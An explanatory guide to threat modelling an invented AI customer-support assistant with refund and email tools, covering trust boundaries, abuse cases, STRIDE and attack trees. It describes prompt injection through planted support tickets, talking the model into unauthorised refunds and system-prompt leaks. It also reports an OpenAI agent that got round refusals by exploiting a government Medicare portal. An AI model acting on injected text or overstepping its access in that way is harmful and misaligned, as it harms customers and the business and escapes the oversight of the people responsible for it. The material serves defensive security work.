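# Abuse-case threat modelling for AI-assisted software: prompt injection, tool misuse, over-broad retrieval and frontend authority

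## How AI-assisted software works and where trust changes hands

Threat modelling means examining a system's design to find what could go wrong with its security or privacy, preferably while the design is still easy to change. Abuse-case threat modelling does this with abuse cases, which describe complete interactions with a system that end in harm to the system, a user or another stakeholder. For each abuse case, the people responsible choose a control, meaning a measure that prevents, limits, detects or reverses the harm, and a test that shows whether the control works.

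AI-assisted software contains a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a review of threats to such systems, also counts the user interface, the databases, the connections to other programs and the modules that process input and output as parts of the system. A threat assessment should cover weaknesses in any of them.

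### A support assistant

An invented system makes the parts concrete. A subscription business, which does not exist, runs a support assistant on its website. Customers type into a chat window in the browser. Behind the window stands the application server, the conventional code that assembles the model's input, receives its output and carries out tool calls. A tool call is a structured request by the model that the application server run a named function with given arguments. The assistant has four tools:

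- `search_docs` searches the help articles and past support tickets and returns the passages that fit best.
- `get_customer` returns a customer's name, email address, plan and charges.
- `issue_refund` pays back a charge. Above $100 a human must approve.
- `send_email` sends a message from the support address.

Everything in the list is ordinary. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* includes account lookups and refunds for lost orders among its first examples of what a tool might do.

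### One request, there and back

Suppose a customer finds two charges of $40 for June and writes to ask for one of them back.

1. The browser sends the message to the application server, along with a cookie that the server issued when the customer signed in.
2. The server uses the cookie to find out which customer is writing. It then puts together the model's input (the developer's instructions, the definitions of the four tools, the conversation so far and the new message) and sends it to the company that hosts the model.
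3. The model returns a call to `search_docs` with the query "charged twice refund policy". The server runs the search, adds the passages it finds to the input and sends the whole thing again.
4. The model returns a call to `get_customer`. The server fetches the record, which shows both charges, and adds it.
5. The model returns a call to `issue_refund` for $40 on the second charge. The amount is below the limit, so the server instructs the payment provider without waiting for a person, and adds the provider's confirmation.
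6. The model returns a call to `send_email` with a short confirmation, and the server passes it to the mail service.
7. The model returns ordinary text and no tool call. The server sends the text to the browser, which displays it.

The customer wrote one message and saw one reply, but in between the server made five requests to the model and carried out four tool calls. In practice, a model may return several tool calls at once, and OpenAI advises developers to write code that assumes it will.

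Step 3 is retrieval from a document index. The business has already split its articles and tickets into passages and stored them so that a program can search them quickly, often by similarity of meaning as well as by shared words. When a request comes in, the server copies the closest matches into the model's input, which is the model's only access to the documents.

### What the model receives

All of this material reaches the model as one sequence of tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the documentation for a widely used software library, describes a chat as a list of messages, each with a role such as "user" or "assistant". The library converts this list into a single sequence of tokens, with special markers to show where each speaker begins. The markers are a convention that a model learns in training. Two chat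 models built on the same base model, Mistral-7B, use different markers, and each would perform drastically worse with the wrong ones.

OpenAI publishes the full layout for its open gpt-oss models, with an example written as one continuous text. The example starts with a system message containing the model's identity and the date, followed by the developer's instruction to use a friendly tone, the definitions of three functions, a user's question about the weather in San Francisco, the model's reasoning, its tool call, and the result (sunny, 20 degrees). In the support assistant, a help article or an old ticket would take the place of the weather result.

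The same document gives an order of precedence for conflicting instructions: system first, then developer, user, the model's own messages, and tool results last. This helps, but it relies on the model to follow the order, and no separate program enforces it. Prompt injection occurs when text in the input changes the model's behaviour against the developer's intent. The application server then receives output in the same format as usual.

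### What the model returns

Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that "the model never runs anything on its own." The model outputs a tool name and arguments, and other code runs the tool. For the four support tools, that code is the application server. The model never receives the code behind `issue_refund`, only the tool's definition and whatever result the server returns.

The exceptions are a few tools, including web search and code execution, that Anthropic runs on its own machines. With these, Anthropic may repeat the loop several times before the application receives anything, and none of the developer's code runs between a call and its execution. The support assistant uses none of these tools.

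A tool call is a proposal that ordinary code can reject, which is probably the most useful fact about this arrangement for security. Deciding what that code should check is harder than it looks. OpenAI offers a strict mode that makes calls conform to the tool's schema, which formally defines the arguments the tool takes and their types. But a request to refund $40 on a certain charge conforms to the schema whether or not the charge belongs to the customer in the chat.

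OpenAI also tells developers not to make the model fill in arguments that the application already knows. If the code has the order number, the refund function should have no order number parameter, and the code should supply the number itself. OpenAI presents this as advice on making calls accurate, but it also affects permissions, because the model cannot supply a wrong value for something the code fills in. The first version of the support assistant does not follow this advice. The model supplies the customer number for `get_customer` and both the charge number and the amount for `issue_refund`.

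### Who is asking, and what they may do

Authentication establishes who somebody is, for instance by checking a password and a code sent to a phone. Authorisation determines what that person may do. A session is the server's record that a series of requests comes from one authenticated person, so the customer does not have to sign in again with every message.

A service account is an identity that belongs to software. The application server uses one to reach the customer database, the payment provider and the mail service. Because the server has to help every customer, its service account can read every customer's record and refund every charge. The database receives the same credentials whichever customer is chatting. In this design, only the application server has both the session, which identifies the customer, and the account with the power to act, so it has to compare the two. Microsoft's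 *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* describes systems of this kind as acting "using real identities and permissions", and it matters whose identity is used at each step.

The business has settled on these rules:

- A signed-in customer may read all help articles, the tickets they opened themselves, and their own account record.
- A customer may ask for a refund of a charge on their own account, up to the amount they paid. The money goes back to the original payment method.
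- A refund of $100 or less needs no approval. Above $100, a member of the support staff must approve it. The limit applies to each refund separately.
- Support staff may read any customer's record and tickets when they are handling that customer's case.
- The assistant may send email only to the address on the account of the customer in the chat, and only about that customer's case.
- The model has no permissions of its own. It may propose any of the four calls, and a call is legitimate only if the customer in the chat could have asked for the same thing.

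Each rule is only an intention until code enforces it. For example, the index behind `search_docs` holds everyone's tickets because support staff search it too.

### Tools from elsewhere

The application server can contain the code for its tools, or it can reach tools that run elsewhere through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI applications to outside systems. Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024 (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). In MCP's terms, the application is a host that runs clients, each connected to exactly one server, and the servers offer tools and documents. According to the MCP architecture pages, the host has most of the responsibility. It keeps the full conversation, passes each server only the information it needs, and enforces the security boundaries between servers.

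The latest version, from July 2026, removed protocol-level sessions. Every request now carries its own protocol version, client identity and list of capabilities, according to the release notes (Model Context Protocol, 2026). In the notes' sample message, the client identity is a program's name, "my-app", and its version number, which do not identify the customer making the request. The server has to get that information through authorisation, which the specification treats separately and which the same release tightened.

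For servers that need to keep state between calls, the maintainers recommend a handle, an identifier that one tool call returns and the model passes back as an argument in the next. They found this more workable than hidden session state because the handle is visible to the model, which can pass it from one tool to another. Since the handle arrives as part of the model's output, the server has the same reason to check it as it has to check any other argument.

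The main MCP software kits are downloaded close to half a billion times a month, according to their maintainers, and Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 950 servers in the company's directory. Developers can therefore easily connect tools that strangers wrote and maintain. If the support business moved `search_docs` to an MCP server, the request would take one more hop, possibly into another organisation.

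### Four questions and seven boundaries

The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* organises the work around four questions. The first is "What are we working on?" The others cover how the system could fail or cause harm, what the team will do in response, and whether the team has done the job well enough.

An earlier version of the questions, in the book introduction *How To Use This Book*, began with "What are you building?" Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, argues for "working on", because "building" suggests that the team must analyse the entire product, including parts that nobody plans to change. The support team, for example, is working on the assistant and its four tools, but it did not write the payment provider's systems and cannot change them. Shostack also resists rewording the third question as "how do we fix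 it?", since a team may reduce a risk, remove the feature that causes it, accept it, or transfer it to somebody else. He uses "a good job" in the fourth question to mean one that is both effective and efficient.

Teams often answer the first question with a data flow diagram, a drawing of the parts and what passes between them, though Shostack also accepts other kinds of sketch. The seven steps of the refund request contain the same information, but they do not yet show the trust boundaries, the points where data or requests pass between parts of a system that its owners trust to different degrees. In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) analysed a healthcare assistant with a web application, an orchestration layer, a model, a store of patient records and several outside services. They placed the threats on eight boundaries and treated every flow across a boundary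 as a possible attack route.

The support assistant is simpler. The $40 refund crosses six boundaries, and a refund above $100 would cross a seventh, where a staff member approves it.

| Boundary | What crosses it | What the receiving side can rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Browser to application server | The message, the session cookie, anything else the page sends | The session, once the server has checked it. The customer controls the rest |
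| Stored text to model input | Help articles, tickets, fields of the customer record | Staff wrote the articles. Customers wrote much of the tickets and some of the fields |
| Application server to model host | The whole input, personal data included | That the server sent it. The business, for its part, depends on the host to keep it confidential |
| Model to application server | Text and tool calls | The shape of a call, if strict mode is on |
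| Application server to database, payment provider and mail service | Requests under the service account | That the server sent them, but not which customer asked |
| Support staff to application server | Approval or refusal of a refund above $100 | The staff member's own session |
| Application server to browser | The reply | That the server sent it. The model chose the words |

Most of these boundaries exist in any web shop, and developers have long experience with them. The crossing from model to application server is the unfamiliar one. Because the developers chose the model and wrote its instructions, they may easily treat its output like that of their own code. But that output depends on everything in the input, including text that crossed the first two boundaries in the table. A sensible starting point is to trust a tool call no more than the least trusted text in the input that produced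 it. For the refund request, that text is either the customer's message or an earlier ticket from another customer.

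## What counts as an abuse case

An abuse case describes one thing going wrong, from the first message to the loss, whereas a trust boundary marks a place where something could go wrong. *Using Abuse Case Models for Security Requirements Analysis* (McDermott and Fox, 1999) proposed the idea because developers without security training were building products that needed security features, and the mathematical models specialists used were too hard for them and their customers to follow.

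A use case describes a complete interaction between a system and its actors, the people or programs outside the system that interact with it. Withdrawing cash from a machine is a use case, and so is the $40 refund. McDermott and Fox built on this idea and defined an abuse case as a complete interaction between a system and its actors that ends in harm.

### Harm, privilege and the abuser

An abuse case is "complete" when somebody suffers harm. McDermott and Fox give the example of a session key, a secret that encrypts one exchange of messages. If an interaction reveals the key to someone who should not have it, they do not yet call it an abuse case, because nobody has used the key to read a message or change stored data. They do call it one if that person then posts the key on a public website. The example is slightly awkward, since posting a key does not decrypt anything either. Presumably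 they count publication as harm because the key's owner can no longer control who reads the messages.

The rule is more useful than the example because the writer must follow an interaction through until somebody loses something. McDermott and Fox want that loss described in the user's terms. For the support business, the writer would put "$40 paid to a customer who was not owed it" rather than "unauthorised function call".

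An abuse case must also state the least privilege needed to do the harm. Anyone with total control of a machine can do anything with it, so designers learn nothing about easier routes from a description that assumes total control. But real attackers may go beyond the minimum, so McDermott and Fox add a range of privilege, up to the most the team intends to deal with. Their example is an online laboratory in which students practise attacks and defences. An intruder who wants to read the exercises needs, at the least, one student's session. At the top of the range, the intruder uses an administrator's rights to install altered system programs.

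Finally, the description covers the abuser's resources, skills and objectives. The laboratory has two kinds of outside intruder. A "Script Kiddie" works alone with other people's tools and will spend about 24 hours on one system. A "Nazgul" has an organisation's budget, can design operating systems and may spend up to 90 days. These details affect the design. McDermott and Fox suggest that a 40-bit encryption key might be enough against the Script Kiddie but not against the Nazgul. That judgement is long out of date. Part of the Script Kiddie profile is too, because someone who could only run other people's tools in 1999 can now ask a language model to write new ones. Teams therefore need to revise their actor descriptions from time to time.

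McDermott and Fox deliberately keep abuse cases ambiguous and incomplete, and call them unfit for systems that need high assurance. A customer can read these descriptions before choosing between changing a feature and accepting the risk of leaving an abuse case unaddressed.

### Misuse cases and unexpected uses

Guttorm Sindre and Andreas Opdahl developed a similar concept, the misuse case, which is a sequence of actions that any person or entity could perform to harm the system. McDermott and Fox keep use cases and abuse cases on separate diagrams, but Sindre and Opdahl draw use cases and misuse cases together and connect them with two relations. A misuse case *threatens* a use case that it can exploit or hinder, and a use case *mitigates* a misuse case that it makes less likely to succeed. In the support assistant, "obtain a refund that is not due" threatens "refund a charge", while "staff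 member approves a refund" mitigates it, but only for refunds above $100. The arrows show which misuse cases have nothing to mitigate them.

OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes free security guidance, starts from the feature, which suits a workshop that reviews a product feature by feature. Its Abuse Case Cheat Sheet defines an abuse case as a way of using a feature that the implementer did not expect and that lets an attacker influence the feature or its outcome. This is wider than the 1999 definition because the influence need not harm anyone. For example, a customer might get the support assistant to write a limerick, which is unexpected but only uses a few tokens. The definition is also narrower because it requires both an attacker and a use the implementer did not expect. A support team expects some customers to lie about refunds, but it still needs to list that as an abuse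 case.

### Threats, vulnerabilities, techniques and bugs

Security writers use several related terms, often loosely. The distinctions below assume that the support business allows refunds only within 30 days of a charge and explains this policy in its help articles.

| Term | Meaning | In the support assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | A possible source of harm | Customers who want money they are not owed |
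| Vulnerability | A weakness that makes harm possible | The application server does not check a charge's age before paying a refund |
| Attack technique | A method that works against many systems | Inventing a promise from somebody in authority |
| Bug | Behaviour that differs from what the developers intended | The chat window shows the wrong month beside a charge |
| Abuse case | A complete interaction that ends in harm | A customer invents a promise from staff, and the assistant refunds a charge from five months ago |

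The missing date check is a vulnerability but arguably not a bug, because the server does exactly what its developers programmed it to do and nobody asked them to include the check. The wrong month is a bug that may never hurt anyone. The same technique can appear in dozens of abuse cases, and an abuse case may depend on several vulnerabilities.

A team that lists "prompt injection" has named a technique, but not what the business would lose or who should prevent the loss. Teams can write abuse cases while a feature is still being designed, before there is any code to check for vulnerabilities.

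### Four hard examples

Customers sometimes get an assistant to recite its system prompt, the developers' standing instructions at the start of the model's input. By the session-key rule, this alone is not an abuse case. If the prompt contained a password and a customer used it to read other people's tickets, the complete interaction would be an abuse case. A business that regards its prompt as a trade secret could also count the leak itself as the harm. Leaking a customer's records is an abuse case by itself, because the customer loses privacy as soon as a stranger reads them.

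A network fault can cause the support business to pay one refund twice, for instance when the payment provider's confirmation gets lost and the server retries. This fits the core definition of an abuse case, because the business loses $40 through a complete interaction. But it doesn't fit the rest of the description, because nobody exceeded a privilege and there is no attacker whose skills and objectives could be described.

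Persuasion is harder to classify. A customer asks for a refund of a charge from five months ago, the assistant declines, and the customer argues until it issues the refund. The customer was allowed to ask, the assistant was allowed to issue refunds, and the amount was below the approval limit. Whether this counts as harm depends on whether the business wants its 30-day rule applied strictly, which it has to decide when it writes the abuse case. Many businesses let human staff make exceptions for a good customer or a sad story, and if this one wants the assistant to do the same, the refund is a loss it chose to accept.

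An agent, a model that works through a task by choosing one tool call after another, can also cause harm without an attacker. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs one case from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models was researching medical spending. It tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. It then found a way to run its own instructions on the server of a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. It read parts of internal program files, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) concedes that its models accessed government websites "in ways they were not authorised to".

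How much harm this did is debatable. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Reading the names of internal files resembles seeing the session key in McDermott and Fox's example. The test file, however, was an unauthorised change to stored data, which they treat as harm. Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, also had to spend days confirming the weakness and strengthening its systems.

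The least privilege is easy to state because, according to OpenAI's notification to the agency, the agent needed no private account or password, so any visitor to the public page had the same access. The objective is harder to state because the agent was trying to answer a question about health spending.

### Whether an abuse case needs a malicious actor

McDermott and Fox's method assumes malice, although their definition does not mention it. They tell the analyst to add a "Malicious Student" alongside the ordinary Student, and to find the least privilege the abusing actor needs to cause the intended harm. Sindre and Opdahl, by contrast, allow the misuser to start a misuse case inadvertently.

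There are good reasons to keep accidents in a separate safety analysis. Faults are not aimed at a system's weakest point, so engineers can estimate from past records how often they happen. Suppose the network loses one payment confirmation in 1,000, and a check for duplicates misses one in 1,000. If the two failures are independent, the business pays about one refund in a million twice. A customer who learns how to cause both failures gets paid twice on every attempt. A team that puts the accident and the fraud on one list may apply the one-in-a-million estimate to both. Safety engineers also have their own methods, such as fault tree analysis, which works backwards from a failure to the combinations of faults that could produce it. McDermott and Fox's test, in which a team with the same skills and resources as the abuser tries to carry out the abuse, makes no sense for a dropped connection.

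Agents fit badly into this division. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the breach was accidental, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. That fairly describes what the company wanted, but the agent did not behave like a random fault. When one agency's site refused it data, it went to another agency's portal and found a weakness there. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described it as getting around blocks that were telling it "no". Past failure rates would not have predicted this, and a defender prepared for a human intruder would have been better placed than one prepared for faults. OpenAI wants AI developers and governments to agree on common ways to handle such behaviour, "whether malicious or unintentional".

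Most controls also can't detect motive. A dishonest customer and a confused one can send the same message, which leads to the same tool call and the same $40 loss. A check in the application server can examine the charge, the account and the amount, but not whether the customer is sincere.

From here on, an abuse case requires harm but not malice. The actor's entry records whether the actor intends harm, is mistaken, or is a program carrying out a task that somebody gave it. This separates deliberate abuse from accidents, so that nobody estimates its likelihood from accident records. A double refund after a network fault counts as an abuse case, but a fire at the data centre does not, because it involves no interaction with the feature and ordinary outage plans can cover it. Software that could injure people, such as the software in a medical device, would still need a full safety analysis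 as well. The drawback of this definition is that "abuse" is a strong word for an accident such as a lost confirmation.

### One complete abuse case

The example below is the refund outside the 30-day period. The description of the actor and the harm, privilege range and interaction fields come from McDermott and Fox's template. The feature field follows OWASP's approach.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
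| Name | Refund of an expired charge |
| Feature | Refunds through the chat, using `issue_refund` |
| Actor | Dishonest Customer, who means to cause the loss |
| Resources | One paying account, a browser, a free evening and tips from other customers on a web forum |
| Skills | Writes convincingly, cannot program |
| Objectives | To use subscription services without paying for them, at this business and others |
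| Least privilege | A signed-in session on the customer's own account |
| Privilege range | Up to control of one support staff member's session, which could also approve refunds above $100. Control of the application server is outside the range |
| Interaction | The customer signs in and asks for a refund of a $40 charge from five months ago. The application server adds the refund policy and the customer's record to the model's input. The model replies that the 30 days have passed. The customer claims, falsely, that a member of staff promised an exception by phone. The model returns a call to `issue_refund`. The server finds the amount below $100 and instructs the payment provider, which returns $40 to the customer's card |
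| Harm | The business loses $40 for a month of service that the customer has already used. A customer with ten such charges could take $400 without any member of staff seeing a request for approval |
| Other routes | The customer gives a false date for the charge, types text that imitates an instruction from the developers, or plants the false promise in a support ticket that `search_docs` later returns |

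The objectives go beyond this one refund because McDermott and Fox use that field for long-term goals that an actor may pursue through several abuse cases. The other routes replace their tree diagram, in which each path from the system down to its target is another way to do the same harm. The table excludes conversations in which the model keeps refusing because McDermott and Fox leave out failed attempts.

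For a designer, the least privilege the abuse requires is probably the most informative entry. An ordinary account is enough, so a stricter sign-in would not prevent the loss. If the Dishonest Customer were replaced by one who sincerely misremembers a phone call, the actor, resources and objectives would change, but the interaction and the $40 loss would stay the same. The application server could stop both customers by comparing the date of the charge with the 30-day limit before paying.

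## Listing the abuse cases of a feature

A team could think of the expired refund without any method. The second case and the tenth are harder, because people left to brainstorm tend to list the attacks they have recently read about. A listing procedure takes them through every part of the feature, including the dull ones. This one has seven steps:

1. State the normal use of the feature in a sentence or two.
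2. Negate the nouns and verbs of that statement, one at a time.
3. Draw the data flow.
4. At each trust boundary, ask who writes the data, who reads it and whose authority the system uses to act on it.
5. For each tool, ask what happens if an attacker chooses any of the arguments, if the same call arrives twice, and if the tool has changed since the team reviewed it.
6. Merge cases that share both a harm and a control.
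7. Rank the rest.

The procedure works best as a meeting. The team needs someone who knows the business rules, a penetration tester, the developers who would build any controls, and a tester who knows how the feature fails in normal use. The business expert explains each feature, the penetration tester proposes ways to abuse it, and the developers judge which countermeasures they could build. Four hours is a reasonable length for the first session.

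### Negating the normal use

The second step comes from SAMM, OWASP's model for assessing the maturity of an organisation's software security. The analyst writes a statement of normal use and inserts "no" or "not" in as many places as possible, typically around the nouns and verbs. For refunds, the support team might start with this statement: "A signed-in customer asks for a refund of a charge on their own account. The server pays it once, after a member of staff approves any amount above $100."

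| Negation | Result | What the team makes of it |
|---|---|---|
| Not signed in | A stranger asks for a refund | The server already checks the session, so there is no new case |
| Does not ask | The server pays a refund that nobody in the chat requested | Something else in the model's input prompted the call, perhaps an old ticket |
| Not their own account | The server refunds another customer's charge | The money goes to the other customer's card. The person asking gains nothing, but the business still loses it |
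| Not once | The server pays the same refund twice | A retry after a lost confirmation would do this |
| Staff do not approve | A large refund goes through anyway | The browser might claim an approval, or somebody might reuse an old one |
| Not above $100 | A large refund arrives as small ones | Four refunds of $100 return a $400 annual charge, and no member of staff sees any of them |

The last row shows how much work people still have to do. Read literally, "not above $100" describes a harmless small refund. Somebody has to ask how a $400 refund could avoid being treated as above $100. SAMM allows for this by having analysts elaborate the raw statements with application-specific concerns.

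Negating a statement also misses any abuse involving something the statement leaves out. Nobody describing a refund would mention other customers' tickets, so the team writes a separate statement for each of the four tools. For example, negating "search returns help articles and the customer's own tickets" gives "search returns tickets that are not the customer's own".

### Asking about boundaries and tools

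The support team's seven trust boundaries already describe its data flow. At most of them, the answers to the fourth step are consistent. For example, a customer types a message, and the server reads it and acts on that customer's behalf.

When stored text enters the model's input, the writer of the text, the person the model is helping and the owner of the authority it uses can be three different parties. For example, one customer writes a ticket in March, and the model reads it in June while helping someone else. Any tool call that follows runs under the service account. The team should expect to find an abuse case wherever these three parties differ. The boundary between support staff and server has a subtler problem. A staff member writes the approval and the server reads it, but the drawing doesn't show how long the server may keep using the approval or how many refunds it covers.

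The fifth step gives twelve combinations for the four tools:

| Tool | An attacker chooses an argument | The call arrives twice | The tool has changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| `search_docs` | A query fishes up other customers' tickets | The business pays for a second search | The index now includes private staff notes |
| `get_customer` | The customer number belongs to somebody else | Harmless with the same number. With a new number each time, it copies the customer list | The record now includes a home address |
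| `issue_refund` | The amount stays just below the approval limit | The customer gets the money twice | The tool reads the amount in a different unit |
| `send_email` | The message goes to a stranger | The customer gets two copies | The tool now attaches the whole conversation |

The model fills in these arguments, but an attacker may be able to influence them through the model's input. If the team assumes that the attacker controls them, it can avoid a long discussion of how easily an attacker can manipulate the model. In the first version of the assistant, the model also chooses the recipient of each email, which makes the abuse case in the first cell of the last row possible.

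The third column is easy to skip because its cases involve no attacker. Suppose `issue_refund` changes from reading amounts in cents to reading them in dollars. A customer with a $400 annual charge is due $4 back for a short outage. The application server still uses cents. Its check treats the refund as $4, well below the approval limit, so it sends 400 and the tool pays out $400.

### STRIDE and attack trees as aids

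Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised STRIDE at Microsoft in 1999 as a reminder of six kinds of threat. Its letters stand for:

- spoofing, or pretending to be somebody else, such as a customer who uses a stolen session cookie
- tampering, or changing data without permission, such as an edit to the amount in a refund request
- repudiation, or denying an action when nobody can prove otherwise, such as a staff member who disowns an approval
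- information disclosure, such as one customer's ticket in another customer's chat
- denial of service, such as a flood of messages that leaves real customers waiting
- elevation of privilege, or gaining powers one should not have, such as a customer who approves their own refund

In the common "per element" version, the analyst checks each part of the data flow diagram only for the kinds of threat that apply to it. An outside party can spoof or repudiate. Data flows and data stores can suffer tampering, disclosure or denial of service. A running program is open to all six kinds.

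Even a chat window with four tools produces many questions. The support assistant has one program of its own (the application server), two stores (the index and the customer database) and five outside parties (the customer's browser, support staff, the model host, the payment provider and the mail service). If the server exchanges data in both directions with the other seven, the diagram has 14 flows. The analyst then has 64 questions to answer, of which 6 are about the server, 6 about the stores, 10 about the outside parties and 42 about the flows.

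STRIDE covers a system's components thoroughly but is weaker on business rules. The customer who splits a refund does not spoof anyone or tamper with anything. An analyst who had already thought of the case might file it under elevation of privilege, but the category alone would probably not bring it to mind. A changed unit of money and a retry after a timeout fit even less well, because neither involves an attacker.

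Attack trees, which Bruce Schneier popularised in 1999, start from the attacker's goal. The analyst puts the goal at the root and the ways to reach it underneath, then breaks each way into smaller steps. An OR node needs any one of its branches, and an AND node needs all of them. With an estimate of effort at each leaf, the cheapest attack follows from two rules:

- effort of an OR node = the smallest effort among its branches
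- effort of an AND node = the sum of the efforts of its branches

Take the goal "get $400 back without a staff approval", with invented efforts in minutes:

- Split the refund into four requests for $100: 20
- Forge an approval: find the field that the page sends (60) AND send it with a false value (5), total 65
- Reuse an approval: obtain a genuine one for another refund (120) AND send it again (10), total 130

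The fastest route takes min(20, 65, 130) = 20 minutes. If the server starts adding up refunds, the attacker needs 65 minutes, which is better but would hardly deter them. These numbers are guesses that the analyst can change. The more lasting benefit is that one goal has produced three abuse cases in different parts of the system, which someone reading the data flow diagram would have found separately or missed.

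### Merging, ranking and the final list

By now the support team has perhaps 25 rough cases, many of them duplicates in different words. The team merges two cases when they share both a harm and a control. Reading one other customer's record and copying the whole customer list become one case because, although they differ in scale, checking that the customer number belongs to the person in the chat stops both. The three branches of the attack tree share a harm but stay separate because they need different controls. A server that ignores the browser's claims about approvals can still accept a genuine approval twice, and rejecting reused approvals still doesn't catch a series of small refunds, which the server has to add up. The team leaves the expired refund off the list because it already has a full description and a date check to prevent it.

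- AC-01: A support ticket with hidden instructions causes the assistant to email a customer's record to a stranger.
- AC-02: A customer splits a large refund into several, each below the approval limit.
- AC-03: One customer reads another customer's record.
- AC-04: Search returns another customer's ticket.
- AC-05: The browser claims that a member of staff approved a refund, and the server believes it.
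- AC-06: The refund tool changes its unit of money, and the server pays the wrong amount.
- AC-07: A timeout leads the server to pay a refund a second time.
- AC-08: Somebody uses an old approval again for a new refund.

Each case keeps its number even when the ranking changes. To rank the cases, the team can start from a standard score such as CVSS, which rates the severity of software vulnerabilities, and let the people responsible for business risk move cases up or down. AC-01 probably belongs at the top because the attacker needs only an ordinary account, the victim does nothing wrong, and nobody can recall a sent email. AC-03 and AC-04 follow because they also expose private data. AC-06 comes next because a single change affects every refund until somebody notices. The three cases that bypass the approval limit come after that. AC-07 is last because it usually costs one small refund,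 which the business can claim back. It is also the only case whose frequency the team could estimate from ordinary payment records. A business with thin margins and little personal data might reasonably reverse half of this order.

### How many threats such methods miss

Andreas Opdahl and Guttorm Sindre, who developed misuse cases, compared them with attack trees in *Experimental comparison of attack trees and misuse cases for security threat identification* (2009). They ran two experiments, with 28 and 35 participants. Each participant worked alone on two threat identification tasks, one with each technique, and the researchers varied the order of techniques and tasks so that practice would not favour either technique. Participants found more threats with attack trees. The advantage was larger in the first experiment, where they started from nothing, than in the second, where they received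 a ready-made use case diagram.

Participants liked the two techniques about equally, and their opinion of a technique did not correlate with how many threats they found with it. A team's enjoyment of a workshop is therefore a poor basis for choosing a method.

Peter Karpati and colleagues repeated the comparison with practitioners at their workplace in *Comparing attack trees and misuse cases in an industrial setting* (2014). Attack trees again tended to produce more threats, but misuse cases tended to produce threats that belong to earlier stages of development, so the researchers recommend using both. That seems right for the support assistant too, where negating the normal use exposes doubtful business rules and an attack tree shows ways around the rules that remain.

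These experiments compare techniques with each other but do not show how many threats both miss. Riccardo Scandariato, Kim Wuyts and Wouter Joosen measured this for STRIDE in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (2015), with 57 final-year master's students in computer science. The students produced about 1.8 valid threats an hour. About 81% of the threats they reported were correct, but they found only about 36% of those they should have found. A finished STRIDE table can thus be mostly correct and still omit most of the threats. The 36% figure depends on a reference list that may itself be incomplete, and experienced analysts would presumably do better than students.

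A second analysis helps if it finds threats the first one missed. If two analyses each find 36% of the threats independently, together they find 1 − 0.64² = 59%, and three find 74%. Real analysts share training and habits, so the true gain is likely to be smaller. Adding people with different jobs should therefore help more than adding people with the same job.

Catalogues of known threats can make up for some missing security expertise. In *The Role of Catalogues of Threats and Security Controls in Security Risk Assessment* (2015), Martina de Gramatica, Katsiaryna Labunets and colleagues asked air traffic management professionals to carry out a risk assessment. Participants without security expertise who used a catalogue identified threats and controls of the same quality as security experts who worked without one. The non-experts complained that catalogues were hard to navigate, especially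 large and general ones. The experts valued them mainly for providing a common vocabulary and for checking that nothing was forgotten.

A language model can serve as one more analyst. *ACSE-Eval* (Munshi and colleagues, 2025) tested several on 100 realistic cloud deployments with documented vulnerabilities. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were best at identifying threats, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the most sophisticated threat models but had trouble categorising threats correctly. Developers have since released much stronger models, so the scores are out of date. A description of cloud servers and networks contains many of the clues to their weaknesses, but the split refund depends on a sentence in the business rules. Even a stronger model, like any other analyst, can find that case only after somebody writes the rule down.

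The team can list the harmful results of the support model's replies and its four kinds of tool call, which are the model's only ways of affecting the outside world. No team can list everything the model might write, and this supports a more basic objection to listing cases in advance. Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, told ReversingLabs, a software security company, that an agent generates its behaviour afresh each time it runs, so nobody can approve that behaviour beforehand. He would rather invest in sensing failures quickly and letting the system adapt, and fast feedback would still help with whatever the list misses.

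### What published lists add

OWASP maintains two lists of risks for software that contains language models. The Top 10 for LLM Applications covers the model as a component of an application. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) reports that the project leads refer readers to the Top 10 for Agentic Applications once the model becomes an actor with tools, memory between sessions and downstream effects. The support assistant answers questions and calls tools, so its team needs both lists.

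The agentic list dates from December 2025. Its entries are agent goal hijack, tool misuse and exploitation, identity and privilege abuse, agentic supply chain vulnerabilities, unexpected code execution, memory and context poisoning, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, human-agent trust exploitation, and rogue agents. Several describe things the assistant lacks, such as other agents. The entry on human-agent trust is more useful, because the support team's eight cases treat the staff member who approves large refunds as reliable. None of the eight covers a customer who persuades the assistant of a false story, which the assistant then passes on to the staff member in a confident summary.

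OWASP published the 2026 edition of its LLM Top 10 in August. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reproduces the ranking with OWASP's official codes, and SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the same order.

| 2026 | Entry | 2025 | In the support assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt Injection | 1 | AC-01 |
| 2 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | 2 | AC-01, AC-03, AC-04 |
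| 3 | Excessive Agency | 6 | AC-01, AC-02 |
| 4 | Supply Chain | 3 | AC-06, if another organisation runs the tool |
| 5 | Data and Model Poisoning | 4 | The business trains no model, but a planted ticket comes close |
| 6 | Unbounded Consumption | 10 | New: a script keeps the assistant busy all night at the business's expense |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | New: the assistant promises a 90-day refund period, and a customer relies on it |
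| 8 | Hidden Context Exposure | 7 | Helps an attacker with other cases |
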